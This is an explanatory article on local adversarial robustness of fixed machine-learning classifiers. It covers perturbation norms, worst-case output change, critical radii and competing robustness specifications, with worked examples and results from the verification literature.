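# Local adversarial robustness: the worst-case change in a fixed model's prediction near an input

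## What does it mean for a fixed model to be robust at one input?

A trained machine-learning model is locally adversarially robust at a particular input if no small change to that input can change the model's output too much, with the limits for "small" and "too much" set in advance. For example, an image classifier that labels a photograph "stop sign" is robust at that photograph if it gives the same label to every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most, say, 1% of the brightness range. The model is fixed, meaning that its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) no longer change and the same input always gives the same output.

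Interest in this property goes back to a surprising result in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took images that neural networks classified correctly and used optimisation to search for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label. For every network they studied and every sample they tried, they found such a change that was hard to see. They named the altered images adversarial examples. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) found the same weakness while studying computer security, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013. Their attacker edits a malicious PDF file until a detector classifies it as harmless, and finds the edit by minimising the detector's score within a maximum distance of the original file. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) treats the two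 discoveries as independent and cites still earlier work on spam filters.

### What comes out of the model

A classifier with k classes first computes k real-valued scores, called logits, one per class. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For example, logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 become probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The label is the class with the highest logit, which also has the highest probability because softmax preserves order. The margin is the logit of the predicted class minus the highest logit of any other class, which is 1.0 in this example. The label does not change as long as the margin stays above zero.

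A regression model outputs a number, such as a steering angle, or a list of numbers instead of a label, so we can only measure its robustness by how far that output moves.

Papers differ in what they mean by "confidence". *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) uses it for the normalised probability of a class. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses it for the value of the class's output node, whatever its scale. Limiting the change in confidence to 0.05 is therefore a different requirement under each definition.

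### Measuring the change to the input

Write x0 for the original input, x for a changed one, and r = x − x0 for the change, a list with one entry per pixel or sensor reading. A norm turns that list into a single length. Three are in common use:

- ℓ1 adds up the absolute sizes of the entries.
- ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squares.
- ℓ∞ is the size of the largest single entry.

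For the perturbation r = (0.03, −0.04), the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms are 0.07, 0.05 and 0.04. The perturbation ball of radius ε around x0 is the set of all inputs x with ‖x − x0‖ ≤ ε. For inputs with two numbers, the ℓ1 ball is a diamond, the ℓ2 ball is a disc and the ℓ∞ ball is a square. At equal radius, the diamond fits inside the disc, and the disc fits inside the square.

The ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 lengths of the same change can differ greatly when an input has many coordinates. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives a change with an ℓ∞ length of 0.1, an ℓ2 length of 2.8 and an ℓ1 length of 78.4. "Robust at ε = 0.1" therefore means very little without the norm, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, includes both the norm and the radius in the specification.

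### From "for all" to a maximum

Early work on the problem usually judged a network by running some attack algorithm against it and counting the successes. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, showed what can go wrong. A network retrained on the adversarial examples of one algorithm looked more robust when that same algorithm tested it, and no more robust under a second, more accurate one. They wanted a measure that did not depend on the attack, so they defined robustness by what is true of the ball. A classifier f is robust at x0 with radius ε if

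for every x with ‖x − x0‖∞ ≤ ε, f(x) = f(x0).

Their own experiments used ε = 20 on the 0–255 pixel scale, or about 0.08 if pixels run from 0 to 1. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, framed the same idea as the safety of an individual decision: the class must not change anywhere in a region around the input. Katz and colleagues gave the "for all" statement in the form that most later work repeats, and added a version in which the confidence in each label must move by less than a set amount. (What should count as a failure of the output is a question of its own; for now, let d be any sensible measure of output change.)

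A claim about every point of an infinite set sounds hopeless to check one point at a time. It becomes more tractable as a claim about a single number:

M(ε) = the maximum of d(f(x), f(x0)) over all x with ‖x − x0‖ ≤ ε.

The model passes if M(ε) ≤ δ, where the tolerance δ is the largest output change the specification allows. If the change at the worst point in the ball is within δ, so is the change at every other point; otherwise, the worst point is a counterexample.

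The maximum exists if the model is continuous. The ball is closed (it includes its surface) and bounded, and by the extreme value theorem, a continuous function on a closed, bounded set of finite dimension reaches its largest value at some point in the set. So "the worst case" refers to an actual input that somebody could feed to the model and look at. Continuity is a mild requirement. Wu and colleagues list fully connected, convolutional, ReLU, max-pooling, sigmoid and softmax layers among those that satisfy a stronger condition, a finite limit on how fast the output can change. Some authors leave out the surface and write < ε. The maximum may then not exist, but a tolerance test gives the same result, because a continuous model that violates the tolerance on the surface also violates it just inside.

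The predicted label changes abruptly from one class to another, so one uses the class scores to check that it stays the same. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) maximises the score of a rival class minus that of the correct class and requires the result to be negative for every rival. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) minimises the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the rival's, so the calculation is the same with the sign reversed.

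### Three questions with one answer

People ask three questions about local robustness: whether the model meets the specification at radius ε, how large the worst change is at ε, and how far from x0 the specification first fails. That distance is the critical radius. It is also called pointwise robustness (Bastani and colleagues), maximum safe radius (Wu and colleagues), "critical epsilon" (Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, *Robustness Margin*), and local robustness radius (*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, 2026).

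All three answers can be read from the curve of M(ε) against ε. A larger ball contains every smaller ball with the same centre and norm, so the curve never falls as ε grows, and a model robust at one radius is robust at all smaller ones. The height of the curve at a chosen radius is the worst change, and the model passes if that height does not exceed δ. The critical radius is where the curve rises past δ, or formally the infimum (greatest lower bound) of the radii at which the model fails. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) expresses this as a single decision problem with two parameters, a distance and a change in behaviour. Minimising the distance gives the closest failure, and maximising the change gives the worst failure.

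A tool that only answers yes or no can therefore recover the other two quantities by repeated trials. *Reluplex* (2017), by the same team as *Towards Proving*, did this on a small network with five inputs and 300 hidden units, taken from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. At one test point the program found a counterexample at ℓ∞ radii of 0.1, 0.075 and 0.05, and proved that none existed at 0.025 and 0.01. The critical radius there lies between 0.025 and 0.05, and testing radii between those two would narrow the range. At another point the program found the network robust even at 0.1, and that query took about four hours of computing.

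One can also fix the radius and vary the tolerance. Katz and colleagues fixed the radius ε at 0.018 for a network from the same family and tried tolerances of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 for the change in each label's confidence. One point failed at 0.01 and 0.02 but passed at 0.03, so the largest change within its ball was between 0.02 and 0.03.

### Why "adversarial", and what stays fixed

The definition doesn't involve an attacker, despite the word "adversarial". It depends only on the worst point in the ball, however unlikely that point is. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) likewise describes adversarial examples as the product of "intentionally worst-case perturbations".

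Random testing is a poor substitute for looking for the worst case. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits whose pixels run from 0 to 1. The classifier still got 51% of the digits right, though they were hardly readable. Changes of about 0.06 per pixel, chosen for the particular network, brought accuracy to 0%. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. They give this as a reason to study the worst case even when nobody wants to harm the system. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) points out that a proof covering the whole ball also covers sensor noise and faulty equipment, provided that the resulting input stays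 inside the ball.

The check is also deterministic. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of lecture notes, describe it as ordinary training turned around: training adjusts the weights to suit the data, whereas here the weights stay put and the search runs over inputs. For given weights, x0, norm, ε and δ, the true answer is yes or no, even when a program runs out of time before finding it. (Models with random weights call for a probability instead.)

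A robustness result applies only to the exact weights that were checked, so a retrained model needs a new check even if the training recipe is the same. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in the random seed. The networks' accuracies were nearly identical, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. The researchers then tried to prove each network robust at 100 test inputs, with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.007 and five minutes per attempt. On average they succeeded at 54.3% of inputs, with a standard deviation across networks of 28.9 percentage points.

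### The linear case, worked in full

If the model's output is a weighted sum, w·x + b, the maximum change can be calculated without a search. Changing x0 by r changes the output by w·r. The largest value of w·r when r has length at most 1 is, by definition, the dual norm of w. When r has length at most ε, the largest rise in the output is therefore ε times the dual norm. The largest fall is the same size, because reversing r flips the sign of w·r.

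The dual of the ℓp norm is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so ℓ2 is its own dual while ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are duals of each other. Take w = (3, −4) and ε = 0.1:

| Norm on the change | Change that lowers the output most | Dual norm of w | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (−0.1, 0.1) | 3 + 4 = 7 | 0.7 |
| ℓ2 | (−0.06, 0.08) | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ1 | (0, 0.1) | max(3, 4) = 4 | 0.4 |

Under ℓ∞, the worst-case perturbation moves every coordinate of the input by the full 0.1, against the sign of its weight. Under ℓ2, it points opposite to w. Under ℓ1, the absolute changes across all coordinates can total at most 0.1, and the worst-case perturbation puts all of that on the coordinate with the largest absolute weight.

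The critical radius is the tolerance divided by the dual norm of w. With a tolerance of 0.35, it is 0.35/7 = 0.05 for ℓ∞ and 0.35/5 = 0.07 for ℓ2. A two-class linear classifier switches label where w·x + b = 0, and the distance from x0 to this boundary is |w·x0 + b| divided by the dual norm of w. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) starts from this formula to derive its guarantees for neural networks.

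The same formula explains much of the gap between random and worst-case changes. If a linear score has 784 inputs, each with a weight of size 0.05, and every input moves by 0.1 in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel and the score typically shifts by about 0.14. If every input instead moves against the sign of its weight, the score falls by 3.92, 28 times as much. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this linear accumulation, rather than nonlinearity or overfitting, was the main cause of adversarial examples in neural networks. Current verifiers, the programs that try to prove robustness, still use the formula. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026), for example, bounds a network above and below by linear functions of the input, then subtracts ε times a dual norm to get a guaranteed lower bound on the margin.

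A lemma in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) shows that applying an increasing function to the linear score doesn't change which input is worst. However, the largest rise and the largest fall may no longer be equal. Two-class softmax applies such a function, the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^−s), to the difference s between the two logits. Suppose s is linear in the input with w = (3, −4), and equals 1 at x0, which gives a probability of 0.73. Within the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1, s ranges from 0.3 to 1.7 and the probability from 0.57 to 0.85. The largest fall is about 0.16 and the largest rise about 0.11, so with a tolerance of 0.12 the model passes if only rises count but fails if falls count too.

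## Which change in the output counts as a failure?

As the sigmoid example shows, the same model can pass or fail depending on which changes in its output count as failures. The main criteria in the literature require the same label throughout the ball, limit how far the output moves in any direction, or limit only a fall (or only a rise) in one chosen number.

### A network small enough to check by hand

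A network with two inputs and three hidden units is enough to tell these requirements apart. Its units use the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves all others alone:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h3 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

z = h1 − h2 + 2·h3

The label is A if the score z is positive and B otherwise. At x0 = (0.5, 0.5), h1 is 1 and the other two units are 0, so z = 1 and the label is A. With an ℓ∞ radius of 0.25, each input can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. The exact range of z over that square is 0.5 to 2, because z equals 2·x2 where x1 ≥ x2 and 3·x2 − x1 everywhere else. z is lowest at (0.75, 0.25), among other points, and highest at (0.25, 0.75).

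The sigmoid function turns the score z into a confidence in class A. That confidence is 0.731 at x0 and ranges from 0.622 to 0.881 in the ball. The score can fall by up to 0.5 or rise by up to 1, while the confidence can fall by up to 0.109 or rise by up to 0.150.

### The label, every direction, or only a fall

Write c for the class that the model predicts at x0, and f_j(x) for the score or probability of class j. The label specification is

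for every x in the ball and every class j ≠ c, f_c(x) > f_j(x).

In other words, the margin stays strictly above zero, so a tie counts as a failure. Vehicle is a language in which engineers write specifications as code, and its tutorial *Proving Neural Network Robustness* follows the same convention for MNIST digits. The tool runs nine queries per image, which matches the nine rival digits. If a model has a single score, as the small network does, keeping the label means keeping the sign of the score. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) states the requirement that way.

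Some definitions use the true class instead of the predicted one. The Vehicle tutorial takes c from the dataset, so a misclassified image fails at x0 itself, even if the prediction stays the same nearby. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, prefer to compare with the model's own output at x0 because, they argue, a training penalty that refers to the true label mixes up robustness and accuracy.

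The invariance specification limits movement in every direction:

for every x in the ball, ‖f(x) − f(x0)‖ ≤ δ.

Casadio and colleagues call it standard robustness. The confidence-based definition from Katz and colleagues is invariance in the ℓ∞ norm.

A one-sided drop specification picks one output i, usually the confidence in the predicted class, and limits only its fall:

for every x in the ball, f_i(x0) − f_i(x) ≤ δ.

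Both formulas are simplified from *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2018). The model in that paper is a random function, so its two problems concern the probability that some point in the ball violates the limit. For a fixed function, that probability is 1 if such a point exists and 0 otherwise. Problem 2 then becomes the invariance specification, in any norm. Problem 1 treats each output separately and "with sign, enabling one-sided analysis", so a violation occurs when f_i(x0) − f_i(x) > δ.

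That sign is easy to get wrong. In the sketch of the proof that follows, Cardelli and colleagues write the difference the other way round, as f_i(x) − f_i(x0) > δ, which is a rise. The problem statement is the version that describes a drop. (To limit a rise on purpose, apply the drop formula to −f_i.) For the small network the direction decides the result. With a tolerance of 0.6 on z, the largest fall of 0.5 passes and the largest rise of 1 does not:

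| Specification on z, with δ = 0.6 | Worst case at radius 0.25 | Result | Critical radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | z = 0.5, still positive | holds | 0.5 |
| One-sided drop | fall of 0.5 | holds | 0.3 |
| Invariance | rise of 1 | fails | 0.15 |

For any radius ε up to 0.5, the largest fall in z is 2ε and the largest rise is 4ε, which gives the critical radii. The same network therefore has three different critical radii at the same input, and the largest is more than three times the smallest.

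### What implies what

Invariance in any ℓp norm limits the fall of every output. No single entry of a list is larger in size than the list's ℓp norm, so

f_i(x0) − f_i(x) ≤ |f_i(x) − f_i(x0)| ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x0)‖p ≤ δ.

When the outputs are probabilities, no single one can fall by more than half the ℓ1 tolerance. Probabilities always add up to 1, so the total fall equals the total rise, and each is half the ℓ1 change. For example, an ℓ1 tolerance of 0.2 limits any single fall to 0.1.

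The converse fails, because limiting how far the confidence in one class can fall does not limit how far it can rise. If the confidence in each of the k classes can fall by at most δ, then none can rise by more than (k − 1)δ, because a class can gain only what the others lose. With two classes this bound is δ, so limiting both falls is equivalent to ℓ∞ invariance. In the small network, a tolerance of 0.12 holds for the confidence in A, which can fall by 0.109, but not for the confidence in B, which falls by 0.150 when A rises.

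Does invariance keep the label? It does if the tolerance is small enough compared with the lead of the top class. Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022), in *PRoA*, use the following condition. Let p1 and p2 be the two highest probabilities at x0, and suppose that no probability moves by more than δ, where δ < (p1 − p2)/2. Then for every x in the ball and every rival class j,

p_c(x) ≥ p1 − δ > (p1 + p2)/2 > p2 + δ ≥ p_j(x).

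If the top class loses less than half the gap between the two highest probabilities, and each rival gains less than half of it, the top class stays ahead. Changes of exactly half the gap can produce a tie. With δ = 0.1, for example, probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) can become (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). In the small network, the two probabilities at x0 are 0.731 and 0.269, so half the gap is 0.231. No probability in the ball moves by more than 0.150, so invariance holds with δ = 0.2. Since 0.2 is less than 0.231, a proof of this invariance also proves that the label stays the same.

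A model's predicted label can stay the same even when its confidence drops sharply. In a two-class model, confidence can fall from 0.99 to 0.51 without changing the label.

A limit on how far the predicted class's probability may drop does not by itself guarantee that the label stays the same. If the probabilities go from (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) to (0.4, 0.599, 0.001), the predicted class's probability has not dropped, so the change passes even with a tolerance of zero, but the label has changed. The limit does guarantee the label if p_c(x0) − δ > 1/2, because the predicted class then keeps more than half of the total probability everywhere in the ball and no other class can overtake it. In the small network, a tolerance of 0.2 on the confidence leaves at least 0.531, which meets this condition. A tolerance of 0.24 guarantees only 0.491, so the drop limit alone no longer guarantees the label.

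Casadio and colleagues use two hypothetical digits to show how requiring the output to move little can differ from requiring the label to stay the same. The model gives the first digit an 85% chance of being a 7. A change to 83% is small and keeps the label, so it meets both requirements. A change to 45% is large and, in their example, turns the 7 into a 9, so it violates both. The model gives the second digit only a 51% chance of being a 7. A rise to 91% is a large change that keeps the label, and a fall to 49% is a small change that flips it, so the requirements disagree in both cases. They conclude that the definitions agree on high-confidence images and disagree on low-confidence ones. This is only a tendency, since a high-confidence input can keep its label while its confidence drops sharply, as in the move from 0.99 to 0.51.

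### Logits or probabilities

The half-gap argument doesn't depend on probabilities adding up to 1, so it also works for logits, and can work better for them. With the earlier logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, the margin is 1.0, so logit invariance with any tolerance below 0.5 keeps the label.

One could also derive the logit tolerance from the probabilities. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that softmax at least halves the distance between any two lists of logits in any ℓp norm, and that 1/2 is the smallest constant for which this bound holds. Much previous work had assumed a constant of 1. Logit invariance with tolerance δ therefore gives probability invariance with tolerance δ/2. In the example, half the gap between the top two probabilities is about 0.21, so this argument is correct but more conservative, allowing a logit tolerance of only about 0.42.

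The logits can change while the probabilities stay the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. For example, adding 5 to logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 gives 7.0, 6.0 and 5.1, with the same probabilities. If brightening a picture raised all of an image classifier's logits by the same amount, a specification that limits changes in the logits could fail even though the prediction had not changed.

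The choice of logits also affects the bounds. The small network's output can be written as the logits (z, 0) or (z/2, −z/2), and softmax gives the same probabilities either way. When z rises by 1, Nair's theorem limits the change in confidence to 0.5 for the first form and 0.25 for the second. The actual change from z = 1 to z = 2 is 0.150.

Probabilities have their own weakness, because they barely change with the margin when they are near 0 or 1. If the margin of a two-class model halves from 10 to 5, the confidence falls only from 0.99995 to 0.9933. A drop specification on the probability would not count this as a failure unless the tolerance were below 0.007. So a tolerance must be stated with its scale, just as a radius must be stated with its norm. A tolerance of 0.6 was informative for the small network's score z, but the network's confidence never moves by more than 0.150 in the ball,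 so it would always pass at that tolerance.

### Slopes and floors

Casadio and colleagues compare the label and invariance specifications with two further ones. Lipschitz robustness replaces the fixed tolerance with one that shrinks towards x0:

for every x in the ball, ‖f(x) − f(x0)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x0‖.

The right-hand side is largest at the edge of the ball, where it equals εL, so this specification implies invariance with δ = εL. The small network meets the specification with L = 4, which gives εL = 1, exactly the largest change in z.

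Invariance does not guarantee the matching Lipschitz bound. For example, an output that climbs from 0 to 1 within a distance of 0.01 and then stays flat satisfies invariance with δ = 1 at radius 0.1, but it needs L = 100, not 10. Casadio and colleagues add that some models satisfy invariance but do not satisfy the Lipschitz version for any L. This requires an infinitely steep slope, like that of the square root of the distance at zero. A ReLU network always has some finite L, though it may be too large to be useful.

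Their other variant, strong classification robustness, requires the true class's output to stay above η throughout the ball. When the model classifies x0 correctly, this is essentially a drop specification in absolute terms, because the output must fall by less than f_c(x0) − η. They recommend η > 0.5 so that the predicted label also stays correct, and use 0.52.

To see what these differences amount to in practice, Casadio and colleagues trained small networks, with 30 hidden units, to satisfy one specification or another. They used images of clothing and of German traffic signs, with ε = 0.1, δ = 10 and L = 10. They then ran the verifier Marabou on 200 test images per dataset. The percentages of images that met each specification were:

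| Training penalty | Clothing: label | Clothing: invariance | Signs: label | Signs: invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Strong classification | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Invariance | 2.0 | 65.8 | 3.0 | 24.0 |
| Lipschitz | 34.0 | 100.0 | 4.5 | 97.0 |

No network met the Lipschitz specification at a single image.

The bottom row shows that invariance does not guarantee the label stays the same when the tolerance is loose. The Lipschitz-trained clothing network met the invariance specification at every image but kept the correct label at only a third of them. Wrong predictions at x0 automatically fail the label specification, but they can't account for a 66-point gap, because a slightly larger network with the same training classified 86.6% of clothing images correctly. The outputs were raw scores that the researchers had clipped to between −100 and 100, and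 a tolerance of 10 evidently exceeded half the top class's lead on many images.

Casadio and colleagues read the table as support for training with a stronger specification than the one to be proved. They may well be right, but the comparison also favours Lipschitz training for a simpler reason. With L = 10 and ε = 0.1, the Lipschitz penalty set a tolerance of εL = 1, ten times tighter than the invariance penalty's δ of 10. Setting δ = 1 would have been a fairer test. The strong-classification penalty's floor of 0.52 guarantees the label only when the outputs are probabilities, and these networks had no softmax layer because Marabou couldn't handle one. That may be part of why the penalty did so little to preserve the label.

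They advise avoiding label specifications where possible, because a ball around an ambiguous image may contain a real boundary between classes, where the label should change. That objection is fair for the digit at 51%. But if the rest of the system uses only the label, the slip from 51% to 49% changes what the system does and the jump to 91% does not.

### Adding confidence thresholds

Afzal, Akshay and Gupta (2025), in *Verifying rich robustness properties for neural networks*, combine the label with the confidence in three ways. They measure confidence in per cent, and each condition must hold for every x in the ball:

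- Relaxed robustness: the label stays the same, or the confidence at x is below a threshold τ.
- Strong robustness: the label stays the same and the confidence in it stays above τ2. This applies only if the confidence at x0 is at least τ1.
- Smoothness: the confidence in the original class moves by less than τ, up or down.

Relaxed robustness is weaker than the label specification because it allows the label to change when the model is unsure of the new one. For example, at a radius of 0.6, the small network's score z can reach −0.2, so the label can change to B, but the confidence in B is never more than 55%. The network therefore fails the label specification but passes the relaxed one with τ = 60%.

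Strong robustness requires the label to stay the same and limits how far the confidence can fall. If the confidence at x0 is C, it can fall by just under C − τ2. Any input with a starting confidence below τ1 passes automatically, however badly the model behaves around it. Smoothness is invariance for a single class, and it can hold even when the label changes, as in the drop from 51% to 49%.

Afzal and colleagues found these changes in networks whose training had included adversarial examples, when each pixel of a small colour photograph could change by up to 16/255 of the brightness range. One network classified a picture as a ship with 96.17% confidence. After a perturbation, it still classified the picture as a ship, but with 22.21% confidence, which is possible because the top class of ten can have any confidence above 10%. For another picture, a perturbation changed the same network's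 prediction from "horse" at 85.64% to "deer" at 24.13%, with "horse" at 20.42%. A different network gave "truck" a confidence of 51.04% for one picture, and perturbations could raise that to 96.57% or lower it to 3.7%.

Most verifiers handle the exponentials in softmax poorly, so Afzal and colleagues replace the confidence threshold with a condition on the gap between the two highest logits. If the gap is below ln(τ/(100 − τ)), the confidence is below τ. For τ = 80%, the critical gap is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the verifier proves that no wrong label leads by that much, no wrong label can have 80% confidence. A counterexample is less conclusive. With ten classes, a gap of 1.39 guarantees a confidence of only 31%, because the other eight classes might share much of the probability. A reported failure may therefore have a confidence below 80%, in which case it would not count as a failure under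 the original confidence threshold.

A weaker specification isn't necessarily easier to prove, either. Some systems show the user a short list of candidates, so Afzal and colleagues also consider whether the set of the k highest classes stays the same. In a relaxed version, it is enough if, at each point of the ball, this holds for at least one k up to some limit. Since k = 1 is the ordinary label specification, any model that keeps its label passes. Counterexamples did become rarer, at 9.4% of cases against 15.7% for the label. But proofs also became rarer, at 58.5% against 71.7%, because the verifier ran out of time in 32% of cases instead of 13%. (The comparison may not be exact, because the traffic-sign networks did not suit the top-k versions.)

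### Matching the specification to the use

Forgiving a low-confidence mistake, such as wrongly answering "deer" with 24% confidence, makes sense only if the system does something safe with low-confidence answers. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar allowance in a specification that covers all inputs, and gives manual inspection as an example of a safe fallback.

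The one-sided drop suits a case in which extra confidence does no harm. Suppose a car brakes whenever the confidence in "stop sign" exceeds 0.6, and the photograph really does show a stop sign. A rise from 0.8 to 0.95 changes nothing, and an invariance specification would count it as a failure for no good reason. A fall from 0.8 to 0.5 means that the car doesn't brake, even if "stop sign" is still the most likely class and the label specification holds. The natural tolerance here is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, because it comes from the decision that depends on the output. (A fall of exactly 0.2 would have to count as a failure, since the car brakes only above 0.6.)

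A rise in confidence is harmless only if the prediction was right. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) studies perturbations that change a model's confidence but not its predicted labels. The most damaging attack lowers confidence in correct predictions and raises it in wrong ones, as far as possible. The paper measures the damage by expected calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. With K classes and an accuracy of q, this error can in theory reach 1 − q/K. For a ten-class model that is right 90% of the time, that is 0.91, and the accuracy is still 90%. A specification that checks only the label would not catch this. The paper also cites user studies in which people relied more on a model when its confidence was high, so overconfidence in a wrong answer is dangerous whenever a person reads the confidence score.

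Sometimes the rise is the whole danger. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, start from inputs that belong to none of the model's classes. The model should have low confidence there, and the worry is that a small perturbation makes it confident. They add a separate network that estimates the probability q(x) that an input is of a familiar kind, and mix the classifier's answer with a uniform guess over the K classes:

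p(y|x) = q(x)·p(y|x, familiar) + (1 − q(x))/K.

The classifier's own probability can't exceed 1, so if q stays below Q throughout the ball, the final confidence stays below Q + (1 − Q)/K, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes and Q = 0.2, that bound is 0.28. Only the small network that computes q needs a proof, so the classifier can be any size. Meinke and colleagues deliberately do not limit changes around familiar inputs, because robustness there tends to reduce accuracy.

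Whether a rise or a fall in a hazard score is more dangerous depends on what the score controls. If the output can cause harm directly, such as the dose a drug pump will deliver, a rise could injure the patient, so a one-sided limit on rises is needed. If a high score triggers an alarm, a fall is probably the worse error, because the alarm then doesn't sound.

Regression outputs often need limits on both sides. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2025) checks a controller for a drone a few centimetres across, modelled on a gliding seed. The controller's single output shifts the drone's centre of mass. Values above 0.187 make the drone pitch down and values below make it pitch up, so neither direction is safe everywhere. The paper requires an output of at least 0.187 when the drone is well above its intended path, and at most 0.187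 when it is well below. Around individual training points, where neither direction is obviously the safe one, the researchers wanted a Lipschitz limit, which bounds how much the output can change relative to a change in the input.

Marabou could not include the input distance in the formula, so they used a fixed tolerance, which turns the requirement into invariance. They set the tolerance to L/ε, but the Lipschitz specification implies εL, which is far smaller when ε is small. With L and ε both at 0.01, where their networks passed at every training point, the limit was 1 instead of 0.0001. As they point out, a counterexample to the looser limit also violates the Lipschitz one, but a pass guarantees far less than the value of L suggests. Their printed code also subtracts the perturbed output from the original without taking the absolute value, so it limits only decreases in the controller's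 output, although increases can also do damage.

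## Which perturbed inputs should be checked, and what is the right answer for them?

The specifications so far compare the output at a changed input with the model's output, or the true label, at the original x0. That works only if both inputs have the same correct answer. If a permitted change turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, a model that still answers "3" passes the label specification but is wrong. How useful a check is therefore depends on which inputs the ball contains and what counts as the right answer for each.

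### What the prediction should match

Write f(x) for the label that the model gives to x, and t(x) for the true label. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions of a successful perturbation in the literature. They differ in the label that f(x) has to disagree with:

| Definition | x is a failure if | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(x) ≠ f(x0) | none |
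| Corrupted instance | f(x) ≠ t(x0) | the true label of x0 |
| Error region | f(x) ≠ t(x) | the true label of every input in the ball |

The label specification is a prediction-change test if the required class is the one the model predicts for the original input, and a corrupted-instance test if it is the original input's true class.

The definitions agree under two assumptions. If the model is correct on the original input, so that f(x0) = t(x0), then prediction change and corrupted instance are the same condition. If the true label is constant across the ball, so that t(x) = t(x0) for every x in it, then corrupted instance and error region are the same condition. Both assumptions are reasonable for a clear photograph that the model classifies correctly, if the changes are too small to notice.

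### A problem where the definitions disagree

Diochnos and colleagues tested the definitions on a problem simple enough for exact formulas. Each input is a string of n random bits. The true label is given by a monotone conjunction, which is 1 if every bit on a certain list is 1, and 0 otherwise. The model has also learned a monotone conjunction, possibly with a different list. Distance is the number of flipped bits, and robustness is the average number of flips needed to reach a failure.

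Under the prediction-change definition, a learned rule with k bits has robustness k/2 + 2^−k. On average, half of the k bits start at 0, and all of those zeros must become 1 to change the answer from 0 to 1. The 2^−k term comes from the rare inputs where all k bits are already 1, so a single flip changes the answer. Under the error-region definition, any learned rule that differs from the true one has robustness at most 1 plus the number of bits in the shorter of the two rules.

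Suppose the true list has two bits, and the learned list has those two and 18 irrelevant ones. Prediction change gives a robustness of ten flips. But setting the two relevant bits to 1, which takes one flip on average, makes the true answer 1, while the model almost certainly still answers 0 because at least one irrelevant bit is 0. The corrupted-instance definition gives about 7.75 flips, because the model is already wrong on roughly a quarter of inputs, which need no flips. FIND-S, a textbook learning algorithm, produces overlong lists like this for many short true rules.

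The two measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. If the true list has a single bit and the model has learned it exactly, no perturbation can make the model wrong, so its error-region robustness is infinite. Its prediction-change robustness is 1, because flipping that bit changes the model's prediction, as it should.

Even under the error-region definition, a small error rate can leave mistakes close to most inputs. For random strings of n bits, with n between 1,000 and 100,000, Diochnos and colleagues calculate that if a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, the average distance from an input to the nearest misclassified one is at most about 1.17√n bit flips, or 117 flips when n is 10,000. The result holds for any classifier and any true rule, but only for uniformly random bits, and they caution that images are different.

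### The case for each definition

Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition as the default. Under it, every counterexample is a real mistake and a perfect model gets a perfect score, while the other two definitions guarantee neither. But Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) point out in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* that robustness under this definition usually can't be measured, because nobody has labels for the perturbed inputs.

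Checking for prediction change requires no labels, so a verifier can do it using only the network's weights, even at a new input that no person has seen. It also keeps robustness separate from accuracy. However, a network that gives the same wrong answer to every input passes, as Wang and colleagues note. A prediction-change result is therefore hard to interpret without an accuracy figure.

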